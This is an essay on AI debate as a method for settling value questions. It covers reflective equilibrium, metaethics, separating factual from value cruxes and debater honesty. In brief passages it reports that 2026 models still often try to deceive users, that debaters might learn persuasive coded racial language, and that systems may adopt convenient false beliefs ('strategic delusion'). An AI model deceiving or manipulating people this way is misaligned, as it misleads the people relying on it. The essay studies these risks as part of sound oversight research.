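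The argument assumes, among other things nobody has established, that people can divide reflection into parts without changing its result. In reflective equilibrium, a judgment about one family can alter a principle, and the altered principle can change the judgments about all the others. A copy who considers a single family knows only what the copy above her has passed on. Passing on more context and repeating the consultations would help, but the result may still differ from that of one person's long reflection. There is also little agreement on what to compare the result with. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, observe that philosophers discuss the method constantly but have made almost no attempts to state it formally. The guarantees for debate need an explicit plan, so someone would first have to write a formal statement of the method.

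The approximation also requires the judge to rule, after a short exchange, as she would after thinking about the disputed point for much longer. Irving and colleagues suggest a partial check: asking for her opinion after each statement. If every new statement still swings her to the other side at the end, the debate is not working. The check needs no answer key, so experimenters can run it on a value question. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since her opinion might also stop changing because she is tired or has made up her mind too early.

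Another assumption is that the debaters can explain to the judge whatever her reflection would uncover. Irving and colleagues warn that sophisticated arguments may depend on concepts she lacks, or on ways of reasoning that no human yet understands. A debater would first have to convince her that the new way of reasoning is sound, which may be impossible.

Debate is limited by what Yudkowsky calls distance, which is how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated volition to her present self. At short distance she would readily agree, at medium distance she would need extended education and argument, and at long distance she would find the conclusion incomprehensible. A debate can reach conclusions at short distance, and a long debate might reach those at medium distance.

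A debater may tell the judge that a wiser version of her would choose the other policy, but still has to persuade the judge as she is. This limit also protects her. Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and are too inclined to interfere.

### Objections to the ideal thinker

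David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks what the ideal conditions are for. If two people disagree about the time, it makes sense to trust the one with the accurate clock, because the clock tracks the time. But if a policy is right because someone would approve of it under ideal conditions, there is no independent fact for the conditions to track. The theorist then needs another reason to count full information, but not a good mood, as an ideal condition.

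David Sobel replied in 2009 that people care about things as they really are. Fred wants the diamond, so correcting his belief about the boxes serves a wish he already has. The reply works for Fred and Lonnie but helps less with the immigration judge, who could know every fact about both policies and still be undecided. Idealizing her judgment has to involve more than supplying facts, and each addition favours someone. If she must vividly imagine every family that a policy would separate, their suffering will weigh more heavily with her than a small tax rise spread over millions of households. A theorist who thinks that is the right emphasis has already taken a position on the policy.

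The demand for full information also has problems. Sobel argued in 1994 that one person could not know at first hand what every possible life is like. For example, part of the experience of living in a closed religious community is never having known other ways of life, and someone who has already lived in those ways can't have that experience. Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that someone who could absorb so much would still have the authority to speak for the original person, since that person's character would have changed.

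Railton's version softens this, because his informed self gives advice rather than choosing for herself. Yet an adviser with that much knowledge might find the original person's projects trivial. Yudkowsky's answer is to give positive instructions less weight as the adviser becomes more remote, while letting warnings keep more of their force. For example, if our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it may be a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

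No real judge comes close to omniscience, so one could settle for a judge who is careful and well informed. But her judgment may depend on the order in which she learns things. If she reads a deported child's memoir before she reads about housing costs, she may weigh the two differently than if she had read them in the opposite order. Rawls conceded that a person may have no unique reflective equilibrium and that the course of her reflection may affect where she ends up. Experiments have found order effects even among professional philosophers.

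Someone then has to choose among the ways of reflecting. If the judge chooses by her present preferences, those become the only preferences she cannot be mistaken about, and she might choose a procedure that never shows her uncomfortable evidence. If her improved self chooses, we first need to know how she should improve, which was the original question. It is also not enough for her to endorse the procedure afterwards, because cult recruits usually approve of the methods that converted them.

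The most convincing reply is to tolerate some indeterminacy, since many useful concepts have borderline cases. If nearly every sensible way of reflecting would lead the judge to condemn a policy of detaining children to frighten their parents, she has good reason to condemn it, even though the same procedures disagree about work visas. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability in an extrapolated volition "spread" and self-contradiction "muddle". He thinks an AI system that finds too much of either should leave the question pending and call a programmer.

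Debate could do something similar if, as Irving and colleagues propose, the judge rewarded a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that nobody could do better. On the vacation question, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare. Bob would then have to show an advantage of Bali that the judge does not find offset by some incomparable advantage of Alaska. The rule needs careful balance, since debate would be useless if admitting ignorance always won. Experimenters would notice if Alice admitted ignorance constantly, but they might not notice cases where she should have admitted it and Bob could not win by pointing that out.

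Irving and Askell discuss a more basic doubt raised by the economist Robert Sugden, who rejects the picture of a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside an "error-prone psychological shell". All the standards described so far resemble that picture to some degree, because they treat error as something to remove. The immigration judge's loyalty to her fellow citizens might be a bias towards her own group or one of her values. Someone has to decide which it is before debiasing can start, and psychology alone cannot settle the question. Irving and Askell admit that reflective equilibrium may not be a well-defined concept for actual humans.

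Rawls's method can accommodate part of this objection because it does not require the judge to give up her loyalty beforehand. She can reflect on it and see whether she still holds it after considering the arguments. But then the reflection helps to form her values as well as reveal them, and a debate used in its place would do the same.

Brandt raised a different objection to equilibrium. He argued that confidence in a moral belief is no reason to think it credible, so a set of beliefs could fit together perfectly and still be fiction. Defenders answer that the process of testing beliefs against rival principles justifies them. They concede that someone firmly committed to random killing might still favor it at the end of the process, much as a committed creationist might go through the motions of science. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that moral philosophers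 have little choice but to rely on human judgment, since nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the method is reliable.

### What perfect debate would converge to

Proponents of AI debate hope that the honest side will win. On a value question, this hope is meaningful only if there is a right answer and the verdict could differ from it. Metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether any of them are true, offers competing accounts of what that answer could be.

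Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *The despair of normative realism bot* describes a demanding form, non-naturalism, on which moral facts exist in addition to the facts in our best scientific picture of the world. Other realists think moral facts are natural facts. On either view, a policy can be unjust even if the judge would approve of it after a thousand years of thought.

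If moral realism is true and people's moral intuitions are mostly reliable, debating a value question is like debating the photograph of the cat, with each firm judgment about a case acting as a pixel that the judge can see. A debater who defends an unjust policy has to explain away one such judgment after another, and those explanations have to be consistent with each other. Perfect debate would then tend towards the moral truth, and the honest side would win in the same sense as in a debate about a fact. This is the most favourable case for debate, but even here the judge may be wrong at the one step that the debate finally puts to her.

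The worst case for debate is that moral realism is true but people's moral intuitions are unreliable. The claim that the honest side wins is then still meaningful, but it would often be false. A judge raised in a slaveholding society might find slavery natural. Her other convictions, perhaps about cruelty or her own children, might give an honest debater enough to change her mind. Yudkowsky hopes that extrapolation would show people in advance which of today's ordinary practices their descendants will see as crimes. That can happen only if some of people's present convictions support the right answer. If all of a judge's convictions are distorted in the same way, perfect play leads her to a false conclusion that she does not doubt.

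Sharon Street's Darwinian dilemma (2006) gives a reason to fear that this is our situation if realism is true. Natural selection has strongly influenced which evaluative judgments people find compelling, for example that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. A realist may say that selection had no connection with the moral truth, but then our judgments could be mostly right only by a remarkable coincidence. Or the realist may say that selection favoured ancestors who perceived the truth, but Street finds this scientifically worse than the simpler explanation that such judgments helped people survive and reproduce whether or not they were true. She concludes that realism is false and that moral truth depends on us, which allows us to have moral knowledge.

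Some realists would answer that reflection can correct for evolution. Many people would divert a runaway trolley to kill one person and save five, but would not push a large man off a footbridge to save the same five. Peter Singer attributes the difference to an evolved aversion to violence at close quarters, and thinks it has no moral significance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of reflective equilibrium can weigh his argument as one more theory and revise their judgments accordingly. A debater could present it to a judge in the same way, but the judge could assess it only with her remaining intuitions, including the one that physical closeness doesn't matter. An observer couldn't tell from the debates alone whether the judge's intuitions were reliable, because the judge would settle on an answer and feel sure of it either way.

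Constructivists and subjectivists are anti-realists. They deny that any moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. Constructivists hold that a suitable procedure of reasoning makes moral claims true. Some, following Kant, expect every rational agent to arrive at the same principles. Others, including Street, think the answer depends on the values each person starts with. Subjectivists hold that what is valuable for a person depends on her own attitudes, and many of them mean the attitudes she would have under ideal conditions. If debate approximates reflection, perfect debate would reach the answer that these views count as right. For subjectivists, and for constructivists like Street, the answer it reached for a judge with cruel but consistent values would also count as right.

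If there is no moral truth, the claim that the honest side wins debates is meaningful only if the judge's long reflection sets the standard for a right answer. Suppose Alice persuades the judge to accept a policy that the judge would reject after a year of study. Alice wins the debate, but her answer is wrong by the judge's own standard, so the honest side has lost. If the right answer were whatever wins the debate, the honest side would always win by definition and the claim would be empty. If the judge's reflection could reach several equilibria, the claim has a definite meaning only on questions where those equilibria agree.

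If rightness depends on reflection, researchers could roughly test whether debate leads judges to right answers. They could record judges' verdicts after an hour's debate, give the same people months of reading and discussion, and ask them again. A few months is far short of ideal reflection, and researchers would have to defend their choice of reading. Still, frequent reversals would be evidence against debate. A moral realist would read the results more cautiously, because the long reflection might also have gone wrong.

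Relativists hold that a moral claim is true relative to the standards of a particular group or person, so two judges from different societies could reach opposite verdicts in perfect debates and both be right. A moral debate therefore has no defined honest side until someone specifies whose standards apply. Once they do, part of the question may be easier to check than under the other views. Irving and Askell give the example of a trust game, in which one player hands over money and another decides how much to return. In some communities the correct thing may be to return at least half, and researchers could find this out by asking earlier players what one ought to return.

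Disagreement alone does not establish relativism. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon recommends tracing two people's reflections back to the point where they diverged and asking who made the better decision there. If neither did, he would say that both views may be equally justified, and anyone can accept that without treating truth as relative.

Error theorists, most famously J. L. Mackie, think that ordinary moral claims are meant to describe objective values, which don't exist, so all such claims are false. If they are right, it is false that either immigration policy is fairer than the other, and an honest debater would say so. A judge who follows philosophical arguments wherever they lead might let that debater win, but a judge who is certain that cruelty is wrong would not. The parties could avoid the problem by debating which policy the judge would support after full reflection. That question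 is about her psychology, so it can have a true answer even if nothing is right or wrong. The honest side would then be the one that predicted her correctly, and its victory would not show which policy is more just.

Since nobody knows which of these views is correct, some people would bet that careful reflection leads everyone to the same place. If it does, a person gains by deferring to it, and if it doesn't, she supposedly loses nothing, because no outcome had special authority. The argument is reasonable for someone with no firm views on the question. But someone who already cares deeply about the migrants does have something to lose, since she might give up that concern for a conclusion that a different reading order would have reversed.

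### Whether reflection would converge

Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), defended the view that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He also tried to show that the best versions of three rival theories (Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist) recommend the same principles. He thought that deep disagreement under these ideal conditions would be strong evidence against the kind of moral truths he believed in.

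Nobody can create those conditions, so the hope that people would converge remains untested. Even if they did converge, it might be because they share an evolutionary history, and Street's dilemma would then apply to their agreement as much as to their individual intuitions. Convergence would be stronger evidence of moral truth if it went against what we would predict from evolution and upbringing.

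Others doubt that reflection would bring everyone to the same answer. Yudkowsky thinks it quite unlikely that any single moral theory would compel every open-minded person, though he designed his procedure to find one if it exists. Irving and Askell expect disagreements between people and cultures to persist even at reflective equilibrium. They advise an AI system that meets such a disagreement to pick an action that is reasonable from every side's perspective, or to hold back while people deliberate further. Holding back works less well for immigration than for the release of a dangerous technology, because the existing immigration rules, which are themselves one of the disputed policies, stay in force while people deliberate.

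In *Dialogue*, a 2026 forum conversation, the AI safety researcher known as Davidad argues that language models have found a "natural abstraction" of the good, roughly a concept that capable learners arrive at because it organises what they know better than the alternatives. He dates the change to somewhere between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and says earlier models merely mirrored human values. In his view, the most efficient way to acquire strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts and finding more coherent versions of them, so moral concepts improve along with the rest.

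His interlocutor denies that anyone, human or machine, has found such a concept. He argues that people's moral thinking works close to everyday experience but fails badly beyond it. Models give contradictory answers that depend heavily on how the user phrases the question. As a test, he proposes that anyone who had discovered goodness should be able to answer hard questions, such as what to do about abortion or embryo selection.

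Davidad accepts the challenge. He assigns almost no moral weight to abortion in the first weeks of pregnancy but extremely severe weight once the fetus could survive outside the womb. His opponent replies that many people see weight in the first weeks too, and that survival outside the womb is a poor dividing line because most babies couldn't survive without someone to care for them either. The exchange shows that claiming some grasp of the good was not enough to settle a familiar dispute with one attentive opponent, though it doesn't show that the question has no answer.

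The evidence for Davidad's claim is also hard for anyone else to assess. He says he regained his confidence over the past year by talking to language models about the subject, and he accepts that this should make some readers very suspicious. The other person in the discussion argues that people who spend many hours with any source adjust their associations and tastes to it. Davidad also concedes that models in 2026 still often try to deceive their users. He says this is because they do not robustly act on the concept they have grasped.

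If Davidad is right, two strong debaters have learned a good deal about the answer to the immigration question, and debate would be a way to bring it out. If he is wrong, they have learned what people have written about immigration and what tends to persuade. The judge could not tell which is the case from the debaters' agreement, since in self-play they are copies of one model. Agreement between different companies' models would be only slightly better evidence, because those models learn from much of the same human writing. It would be stronger evidence if developers trained models on the texts of very different moral traditions and the models, debating each other, still reached a conclusion that none of those traditions had taught.

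## Separating disagreements about facts from disagreements about values

A judge may be unable to tell whether two debaters know what is good or only what persuades. She could then have them settle only the factual points in a policy question and let people decide what matters. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* similarly advises leaving moral disagreements to human deliberation. But most policy questions depend on both facts and values, so someone first has to separate the two.

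A crux is a point in a disagreement that would change the conclusion if it were settled the other way. A factual crux is about how the world is, and a value crux is about what matters and how much.

### From a conclusion to a conditional verdict

The debate would begin with a conclusion precise enough to argue about, such as "the city should charge drivers to enter the centre on weekdays" rather than "the city should do something about traffic."

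The debaters then look for a premise that would reverse the conclusion if it were different. Most premises would not. For example, the charge might make the centre quieter, but the debaters don't need to argue about noise if the judge would make the same decision either way.

Next, the debaters classify the premise by asking whether two people who agreed about everything observable could still disagree about it. If they could, it is a value crux. Many premises mix facts and values, and the debaters have to split them. For example, "The charge would cost poor drivers too much" combines a claim about how much poor drivers would pay with a view about how much is too much.

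The debaters argue each factual crux down to something the judge can check, such as a traffic count. Kovařík and Carey point out that a question with several dimensions reduces to a separate debate about each one, so every disputed quantity can have its own debate. The debaters leave the value crux open and return a conditional verdict of the form "if you weigh A above B, then X; otherwise Y".

The debate still needs a rule for deciding who wins. If the judge scored only the factual cruxes, each debater would have an incentive to label its weakest premises as values, which its opponent could not refute. One remedy is to have the debaters argue over the conditional verdict. Alice states the condition under which her verdict holds, and Bob wins if he shows that the threshold lies elsewhere or that she has misclassified a premise as a fact or a value.

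### A congestion charge

Suppose the charge would save the average traveller t minutes a day. It would also fall hardest on low-paid workers who have to drive. A resident who gives fairness and time equal weight thinks this unfairness is as bad as losing 6 minutes a day. Let r be the weight a person puts on fairness relative to time, so that r is 1 for this resident and 2 for someone who cares twice as much about fairness. The charge is worth having if

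t > 6r

Experts put t between 6 and 10 minutes. A person would be indifferent at r = t/6, which is 1 for the lowest estimate and about 1.67 for the highest.

The charge is the better choice for anyone with r below 1 and the worse choice for anyone with r above 1.67, wherever the facts fall within the experts' range. Arguing about traffic models would not change the decision of anyone in either group, and the most useful thing debaters could do is tell them that.

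If r is between 1 and 1.67, the verdict depends on the facts. A judge with r = 1.3 needs to know only whether the charge saves more than 7.8 minutes, so the debaters can concentrate on that and ignore whether the true figure is 9 or 10. Suppose they narrow the range to between 7 and 8.5 minutes. The conditional verdict is then to adopt the charge if r is below about 1.17 and reject it if r is above about 1.42. The judge is still undecided, but residents with r = 1.1 or r = 1.5 now have an answer.

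Debate cannot settle what r any of them should have. It can still help people outside the middle range by checking the range itself, because experts are often too sure of their estimates. In *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998) surveyed 134 specialists in labour and public economics at leading American universities. The economists gave best estimates of quantities in their own fields, each with a range they were 95% sure contained the truth. For most questions, a large share of these ranges did not include the average of their colleagues' best estimates. If the charge might save as little as 5 minutes or as much as 12, the charge is certain to win only for people with r below 0.83 and certain to lose only for those with r above 2.

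Debaters can also dispute the 6 in the formula. If the city spent the revenue on cheaper buses for low-paid workers and this halved the unfairness, the condition would become t > 3r. The charge would then be the better choice for everyone with r below 2, even on the lowest estimate of t. A debater who finds a change like this helps the city more than one who settles the value of t, because people with quite different values can then accept the same policy.

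The formula assumes that fairness trades against time at a steady rate, so no value of r can represent a resident who thinks it is wrong to sell access to public streets at any price. *Environmental Decision Making*, an essay on a proposed dam at Tocks Island on the Delaware River, raises this difficulty for cost-benefit analysis in general, which needs a common unit for intangible values and ordinary costs. It adds that if groups weigh the considerations differently enough, there is no way to go further "on rational principles alone". The city then has to vote or bargain, and people can use the conditional verdict to see what they are voting about.

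### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, developed a technique called double crux for finding cruxes. Two people who disagree about a claim A look for another claim B that they also disagree about and that both their views of A depend on. In CFAR's example, A is that middle school students should wear uniforms, and B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. The supporter would drop A if she stopped believing B, and the opponent would accept A if he came to believe B.

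The two people start by defining their terms and choosing a specific case. Each lists their own cruxes before hearing the other's, so that neither anchors on the other's reasons. When they find a shared crux, B, each imagines learning that B is true and then that it is false, to check that their view of the original claim, A, would change. They then repeat the process on B until they reach something they can research. CFAR counts finding B as progress even if nobody can settle it, because the two people now agree that A depends on B.

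A double crux may not exist, even when the disagreement looks purely factual. Suppose Maria has an r of 1.5, so she supports a congestion charge only if it would save more than 9 minutes. She thinks it would save 9.5, so she supports it. Tom has an r of 1.2 and needs a saving of more than 7.2 minutes, but he thinks the charge would save only 6.5, so he opposes it. They argue about traffic, but if a debate convinced them both that the figure is 8 minutes, they would swap sides.

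Double crux depends on cooperation. CFAR observes that people in ordinary arguments have an incentive to hide the structure of their beliefs so that opponents cannot attack it. Two debaters in a zero-sum game have the same incentive. The judge has no such incentive and knows best what would change her mind, so it may work better if she names the cruxes and the debaters argue about them.

CFAR says the technique requires confidence in objective truth. Its examples of questions that have an answer, however hard to find, include whether orange is superior to green. It also advises people to discuss what they could observe rather than what is good or bad. Neither the requirement nor the advice helps Maria and Tom once they discover that they disagree about fairness.

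CFAR's evidence for double crux is its own experience. Its essay reports that even clumsy attempts seem to help and asks readers to send in anecdotes. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien lists the technique's status as "Preliminary/tentative". Reports from teachers about people who chose to learn a method cannot show that it works better than an ordinary patient conversation.

### A referee between hostile experts

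A better-documented attempt to isolate factual disputes comes from a 1970s controversy over high-voltage power lines in New York State and Minnesota. Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, describe it as a trial of one part of a "science court", a proposed procedure in which expert judges would rule on disputed facts and leave the policy to others. Mazur refereed. Marino and Becker argued that the lines' electromagnetic fields might harm people, and four other experts argued that they would not.

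Marino and Becker's first list of factual claims stated that such fields can cause biological effects in humans, that effects from power lines are likely, and that nobody can show that any likely effect is harmless. Most of the opposing experts called these claims vague and untestable. To refute the first claim, they would have had to prove that the fields have no biological effect of any kind.

According to the revised list, people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, stress, nervous and cardiovascular function, and behaviour. The list included measurements for each, such as weight, blood pressure and reaction time. Two opposing experts now found the claims specific enough to call false. A third still thought them almost impossible to judge and suggested improvements, and the fourth did not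 comment. The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker had believed that one opponent thought biological effects were impossible, but he told Mazur that he did not think so.

Mazur then tried to get the experts to debate, but those who defended the lines refused, partly because they thought a public hearing would lend their critics credibility. Mazur and colleagues call the separation of facts from values largely successful, though two of the three were parties to the dispute and they tested it on only one case. AI debaters will not refuse to take part, but officials and companies can still ignore a factual verdict that hurts them.

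A claim can be purely factual and still be useless in a debate. Mazur and colleagues mention a scientist's claim that supersonic aircraft would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent", which even a tiny reduction would confirm. A judge could guard against this by requiring each debater to say in advance what observation would prove its claim wrong.

### Where facts and values mix

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to try to sort premises into factual and evaluative ones. Hilary Putnam's main example in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) was the word "cruel", a thick concept, meaning one that describes and evaluates at the same time. Someone who calls the detention of migrant children cruel both describes the detention and condemns it. Putnam argued that the word cannot be split into a neutral description plus disapproval, because a person who did not share the evaluative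 point of view could not work out which new cases count as cruel.

If Putnam is right, a scheme that sorts premises into facts and values has no correct place for "this policy is cruel." The debaters could replace that claim with narrower ones, such as how long officials hold the children and how many of the children later suffer from anxiety. The judge could then check the facts, but she may lose sight of why they matter. Mazur and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that only blatant value judgments need to be separated out, and that values every side shares can stay in the factual claims without causing trouble. Their reply works if both sides would call the detention cruel, but not if they disagree about that.

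Technical terms can also hide a choice of values. The average number of minutes saved counts a banker's minute the same as a cleaner's, and it may leave out people who stop travelling because of the charge. Fuchs and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they asked what share of American net worth the richest 1% of households held. They had thought the question was purely factual, but some respondents did not know whether to include pensions or the value of future Social Security payments. The right definition of net worth depended on why one wanted to know.

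Their survey also asked whether the government should redistribute more income, then repeated the question on the assumption that redistribution would not make the economy less efficient. Support rose by about 12 points on a 100-point scale among the labour economists and 16 among the public economists. Part of the opposition that looked like a matter of values was therefore a belief that redistribution reduces efficiency. A judge could likewise answer a value question twice, under two different assumptions about the disputed fact.

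Values also affect how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist must decide whether it is strong enough to accept one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the debate leaves the judge 70% sure that the charge saves more than 7.8 minutes. Whether that settles the crux depends on whether she would rather risk a pointless charge or risk missing a useful one. She could report the 70% and leave the decision to others. Rudner anticipated this reply and said that settling on a probability also means accepting a hypothesis, here that the probability is 70%. That is true, but people who weigh the two mistakes differently can still use the figure to make their own decisions.

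People can also disagree about which facts count. One resident may think the decision should depend on travel times, another on air quality, and a third on whether small shops survive. A debater who gets the judge to focus only on travel times has helped the case for the charge without saying anything false. The opponent can bring up the shops, but whether they matter enough to be a crux is a question of value.

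A debater may even present a value as a research finding. Alice might say, "Studies show the charge is fair, because the people who pay it earn more than average." Studies can establish who pays, but not that fairness depends on the average payer rather than the worst-off one. Bob can expose this unstated premise by asking what measurement would prove the charge unfair. He has a reason to do so only if he expects the judge to care, and a judge who shares the premise may not notice that Alice has assumed it. Irving and Askell warn of a worse version, in which AI systems learn to put policy arguments in coded racial language because it sounds more convincing.

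Political loyalty can turn a disagreement about facts into one about values, even when both sides still argue about the facts. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), an experiment with about 1,100 American adults. Participants interpreted a small table of results. Some were told it showed whether a skin cream cured a rash, and others were told the same numbers showed whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. People who were good with numbers read the skin cream table more accurately. On handguns, their skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives were further apart than the least numerate. Later replications have had mixed results on whether skill with numbers widens the gap.

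Such judges may give different verdicts on t because they disagree about r. This is one reason researchers have tried AI debate on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Experts' factual beliefs may be less closely tied to their values. In the survey by Fuchs and colleagues, the median correlation between economists' values and their estimates of economic quantities was 0.18 in labour economics and 0.15 in public economics, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

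### How far facts move opinions

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists who disagree about policy usually do so because they predict different consequences. If he was right, a debate that settled the facts would settle most policy disputes too. But Fuchs and colleagues found that the policy opinions of the economists they surveyed were more closely correlated with values than with factual estimates. The median correlation between values and policy opinions was 0.53 in labour economics and 0.35 in public economics. Between factual estimates and policy opinions it was 0.18 and 0.13, and it was hardly higher when they looked only at estimates that theory linked to the policy in question. For example, an economist who expected a higher minimum wage to eliminate many jobs should be less keen on raising it.

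These figures probably understate the role of facts. Fuchs and colleagues admit that respondents read some of the factual questions differently, which weakens any correlation. Only 39% of the labour economists and 66% of the public economists they approached responded. Correlations also cannot show what would happen if someone changed an economist's estimate.

Experiments can separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. In *Understanding Tax Policy*, Stantcheva (2020) showed instructional videos to representative samples of Americans. A video about who gains and loses from income or estate taxes significantly raised support for more progressive taxes. A video about the taxes' effects on economic efficiency had no effect. A third video, which explained the trade-off between distribution and efficiency, also raised support. Conversable Economist's *What Is Behind People's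 Views on Tax Policy* (2021) includes her own summary that distribution outweighs efficiency even when people see both. She attributes the gap between Democrats and Republicans to their ideas of fairness and views of government, not to different beliefs about efficiency.

The result suggests that facts change people's views when they concern something those people already care about. But the video on gains and losses may also have made viewers think more about fairness. In the congestion charge example, the video could have changed their beliefs about the size of the unfairness, or it could have raised r.

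Correcting a single fact has often changed people's opinions less. Kuziemko, Norton, Saez and Stantcheva (2015), in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, gave randomly chosen Americans information about income inequality and taxes. The information made them much more worried about inequality but barely moved their views on most tax and transfer policies. Support for the estate tax, however, doubled when people learned how few estates pay it. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, ran seven survey experiments over 11 years. Americans overestimated the number of immigrants, and accurate figures lowered their estimates but hardly changed their attitudes to immigration.

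People who keep their view on immigration after learning the correct number of immigrants may not be stubborn, because their view may never have depended on the number. Similarly, a resident with an r of 0.8 has no reason to change her mind about the congestion charge when she learns that it saves 7 minutes and not 9, because she would support it either way. An experimenter could distinguish stubbornness from a view that doesn't depend on the corrected fact by asking people beforehand which fact would change their minds, and then correcting only that one.

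## What honesty requires of a debater on a value question

The experiments on taxes and immigration gave people facts that researchers had already checked. In an AI debate, both the facts and the arguments about what matters come from debaters trained to win. The judge would like them to be honest, but it is unclear what counts as honesty on a value question.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI system truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it says only what it believes. A forecaster who sincerely predicts rain on a day that stays dry is honest, but her forecast is false. The paper proposes holding AI systems to truthfulness, because people can check a statement against the world without finding out what the system believes. They can check the claim that a congestion charge will raise £40 million a year in this way, but not the claim that the charge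 is unfair, because they disagree about what to check it against.

If the right answer is whatever the judge would conclude after long reflection, a debater is truthful when it correctly tells her what she would conclude, and honest when it tells her what it expects her to conclude. Its own moral opinion is irrelevant. If moral realism is true, that opinion matters, because it is a belief about the fact in dispute. The instruction "say what you believe" could therefore mean "say whether the charge is unfair" or "say whether this judge would find it unfair after a year of thought". A debater could honestly answer yes to one and no to the other, so the developer has to specify which question it should answer.

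Experimenters have mostly avoided this problem by assigning sides on questions with an answer key. Irving and colleagues did this in their experiment with handwritten digits. They reasoned that if the honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy and a well-trained debater would adopt it. This reasoning requires the experimenter to know which answer is the lie. Suppose Alice has to defend the congestion charge, Bob has to oppose it, and Alice wins 70 debates out of 100. The charge may be right, it may be easier to defend, or the judge may have favoured it from the start. Nobody can tell which debater was assigned the lie, so the result is not evidence that honest debaters beat liars.

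Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, add that an answer key shows which answer is false, but not whether the debater defending it is lying. A debater convinced of a wrong answer can argue for it as effectively as an opponent convinced of the right one.

### Whether a lie has to be false

Suppose Alice tells the judge that the charge will fill the buses. She believes it will not, but the next year's figures show that it did. On the subjective view of lying, she lied, because she asserted something she believed to be false. On the objective view, she only tried to lie, because a lie must also be false.

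*Objective falsity is essential to lying* (Turri, 2020) defends the objective view with evidence from fields including lexicography and developmental psychology. The philosopher Alex Wiegmann defends the subjective view. Both philosophers appeal to how ordinary people use the word "lie". In an experiment by Coleman and Kay (1981), a girl who wants to miss an arithmetic test tells her mother she is sick, and it turns out that she is. Of 68 people, 50 leaned towards calling this a lie. Turri and a co-author later told a similar story and asked people whether the speaker actually lied or only thought she had. About three-quarters said she only thought so. Wiegmann objects that this choice makes no sense on the subjective view, where nobody can be mistaken about having lied in this way. People may have picked that option just to note that the statement was true. In an earlier study by Wiegmann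 and his colleagues, similar options spelled out that the statement was true, and over 70% said the speaker had lied.

The dispute matters more for value questions than for factual ones. If neither answer to a moral question is true or false, then on Turri's view no answer to it can be a lie, however cynically a debater gives it. Carro and colleagues therefore adopt the subjective view for their debates on moral questions. (They cite Turri as well as Wiegmann in support of it, although Turri argues the opposite.)

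Honesty may require more than sincerity. The philosopher Matt Dougherty argues that honest acts "aim at the truth". On his account, a debater that reports a moral view it has never examined falls short of honesty even though it is not lying.

### Measuring what a model believes

On the subjective view, an experimenter has to know what a model believes before accusing it of lying. Carro and colleagues started with 300 questions, mostly moral scenarios. In one, the model plays a scientist who realises that the military will probably use her creation for mass destruction, and it must say whether she keeps working on the project. They asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model was inconsistent, which left 145.

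They also measured how much each model's answers varied over six repeats, using the entropy

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each category (the two possible actions, or a refusal to choose). H is 0 if all the answers agree and about 1.10 if they split evenly three ways. One stray answer out of six gives 0.45. The models averaged between 0.011 and 0.021. GPT-4o's average of 0.012 is what a model would score if it gave a single stray answer on four of the 145 questions and never wavered on the rest.

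Carro and colleagues call the method "relatively weak", and the models' consistency is weaker evidence of belief than it looks. The prompt ruled out neutral answers, so a model with no view would still have picked a side. A model can also repeat an answer without believing it, just as a company spokesman can. The consistency is partly due to the selection, which removed more than half of the questions. Those were probably the ones on which the models had the least settled views, and on which a judge would most want a debate.

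Carro and colleagues describe two stricter tests from other researchers. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, among other things, before crediting a model with beliefs, but nobody can check accuracy without an answer key. Kabir and colleagues measure how well a model keeps its position under argument. On a moral question, this could penalise a model for reasonably changing its mind when it hears a good objection.

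### Rules for the debaters

A developer could tell debaters to argue only for views they hold. This would rule out defending a policy the debater thinks is wrong in order to win, but not using false statistics to support a sincere view. It would also weaken the opposing case, since two copies of one model will usually hold the same view and neither would have a reason to make the best argument against it. A debater could make that argument honestly by labelling it as the best one for a view it rejects.

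This rule could also encourage convenient beliefs. Evans and colleagues warn that a system allowed to say only what it believes has an incentive to believe a falsehood if it gains from saying it, which they call strategic delusion. A system with convenient beliefs about traffic will eventually make a bad forecast, but one that has come to think the charge is fair because judges like to hear so may never encounter evidence against its view.

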